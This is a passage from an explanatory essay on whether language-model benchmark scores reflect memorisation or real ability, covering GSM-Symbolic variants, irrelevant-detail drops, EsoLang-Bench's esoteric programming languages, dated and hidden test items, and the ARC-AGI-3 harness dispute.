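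Whether the drop is statistically significant depends on whether the original score is treated as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact when they tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it, and they found a significant difference for nearly all models. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova and colleagues object that the original score also comes from a sample, of only 100 questions, so a two-sample test is needed. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

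A third comparison, which seems fairer than the other two, is between the original score and the spread of scores on the 50 new sets. If the original questions are ordinary products of their templates, their score is a 51st draw from the same distribution. Gemma's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the new sets, which would happen by chance about one time in 200. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above, and GPT-4o's is almost exactly average. So there is fairly good evidence of a drop for Gemma, weak evidence for Phi and none for GPT-4o.

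Most of the 25 models scored lower on the variants, but they all answered the same 100 questions, so their results are not independent evidence. If the originals were slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants. The new questions have somewhat more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models they checked could add such numbers almost perfectly, but they tested this on separate sums, not on steps in a word problem. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by discarding problems until the sizes of the answers matched.

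*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-examined 20 models with a method that lets difficulty vary by question. It found some specific weaknesses, but the drops in score were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset. The evidence for a problem may be stronger outside English. According to Kosei Uemura's profile page at Mila, a benchmark called MGSM-Pro changed the numbers in questions in nine languages, and scores fell a lot in many of the languages with little training data.

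### Irrelevant information

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on such questions, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

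These drops are too large to be explained by the choice of statistical test. They are also hard to interpret as a failure of arithmetic, because the models did the sums correctly but misjudged what the question was asking. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on them can learn to use every number it is given. This shortcut works on GSM8K but fails when a problem contains a number that isn't needed. Eight examples of the same question without the irrelevant sentence did not help most of the models, which suggests that the tendency was strong.

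### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) changed the whole notation, whereas changing a number leaves most of a problem familiar. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked models to solve them in five languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. A program solved a problem only if it passed all six of that problem's tests.

| Language | What a program consists of | Public code repositories | Most problems solved by any model |
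|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 5 of 80 |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid that the computer can read in several directions | 86 | 9 of 80 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 of 80 |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1 of 80 |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue in the form of a play | 11 | 2 of 80 |

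Python has about 685,000 repositories by the same count. The best of the five models tested solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, so the problems were not too hard. In the rare languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest of the four levels. GPT-5.4 had the best result, 11.2% in Befunge-98, with up to five attempts and an error report after each. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

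Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop to the languages' scarcity in the training data. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but that doesn't make them equally easy to use. In Python, a single plus sign adds two numbers. Brainfuck has no command for this, so a program needs a loop such as `[->+<]`, which subtracts one from the current cell and adds one to the next until the current cell reaches zero. The program also has to convert typed digits into numbers and back. An experienced programmer with the manual would be much slower in Brainfuck than in Python and would make more mistakes.

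The number of repositories also predicts the scores poorly. Befunge-98 is much rarer than Brainfuck but gave the best result, and Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98 but no model solved anything in it. The design of the languages must matter too. A fairer comparison would use a newly invented language that works like Python but has different keywords. If models did well in it, most of the drop in EsoLang-Bench would be due to how awkward the languages are.

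The types of error help distinguish unfamiliar syntax from poor reasoning. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were not valid programs. In Whitespace, for example, models often added visible characters. An invalid program is almost no evidence of whether the model could work out the algorithm. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of the attempts were invalid, while 35% to 60% ran but gave the wrong output. Sharma and Chopra report that the model usually recognised the right algorithm but made mistakes translating it, such as moving one cell too far along the tape.

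The same models solved the problems in Python, so "missing reasoning" is too broad a description of their failure. But translating an algorithm into Brainfuck's eight commands, with the manual available, also takes reasoning, and they did it badly. A comprehension check like the one for base 9 would help here, because a model that can say what a short Brainfuck program does but can't write one knows the commands and has trouble planning with them.

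The test conditions also limit what can be concluded from the scores. Each response was limited to 32,000 tokens, which may leave little room for a long program if the limit includes the model's reasoning. The models also couldn't write a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, as a programmer might.

Sharma and Chopra expect the benchmark to resist contamination because nobody earns money from programs in these languages, so developers have no reason to train on them. But if the benchmark becomes well known, developers could train on these languages to raise their scores. They could write a program that translates Python into Brainfuck and use it to generate as many checked training examples as they wanted. Scores would probably rise, but they would no longer measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar language.

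### Late and hidden items

Waiting for new items to be published is a less laborious way to get unseen ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that Sharma and Chopra cite, keeps adding new problems. If each problem has a publication date, a tester can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. The training data cannot contain copies of these problems if the developer gives the correct cutoff date and no later stage of training used newer material.

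A lower score on the later problems might mean that the model had memorised earlier ones, or that the later problems are harder. Comparing it with a model trained on more recent data can separate these explanations. Suppose a model whose training data ends in June solves 70% of the problems from before June and 50% of those from July to December. If a model trained on data up to the following January solves 75% of both groups, the later problems are probably not much harder, and the first model's drop is stronger evidence of memorisation. If the second model's score also falls by 20 points, the comparison doesn't strengthen the evidence for memorisation.

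A recently published problem isn't necessarily a new task. Many contest problems can be solved by the same method as an earlier one, like the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, so a high score on recent problems doesn't show how much the model had to work out for itself.

Testers can also keep the items secret, but this protects a test only partly, because most commercial models run on their developers' computers and a tester has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret but had to send questions to these developers. They thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back some problems so that they could detect a leak later. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which it could no longer count as hidden from new models.

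### ARC-AGI-3

Even a test with hidden items and new rules can become familiar to models. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark, puts a player in small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

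The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on what the model can observe, records earlier moves and carries out the model's actions. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text available to the model at each step). The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) stresses that the difference between the two figures is not an improvement over time.

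Both scores came from the same model, so a better model can't explain the 37-point difference. A long game can produce more text than a model can use well at once, and a harness that keeps the useful parts gives the model a record of what it has already tried. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the harness contributes. Keeping good notes helps with any long task, and users of OpenAI's products may have this help too, but advice about how ARC-AGI-3 games tend to work would do part of the task for the model. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation treats the score from that harness as the like-for-like figure.

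The harness does not explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Newer models may be much better at exploring unfamiliar situations, or their developers may have prepared them for this kind of test. After March, every developer knew that ARC-AGI-3 consisted of short games with hidden rules, and could have built thousands of similar games for reinforcement learning without seeing any of the hidden test games. Each test game would then be new to the model, but the general problem would be familiar to its developers, a distinction Chollet drew in 2019.

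Both explanations could be true, and practice on many games with different rules might itself teach a model to explore well. Either explanation could produce a rise this fast, so the speed doesn't show which is right. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

It would be useful to test the March and September models, with the same harness, on new interactive tasks that no developer knew about. The tasks would have to require exploration without looking like ARC-AGI-3 games. For example, a model might have to find out how undocumented laboratory software works by trying its commands. If the newer models had mostly learned how to play ARC-AGI-3, they should lose most of their lead. If they kept it, preparation for the format would be a poor explanation for the rise.
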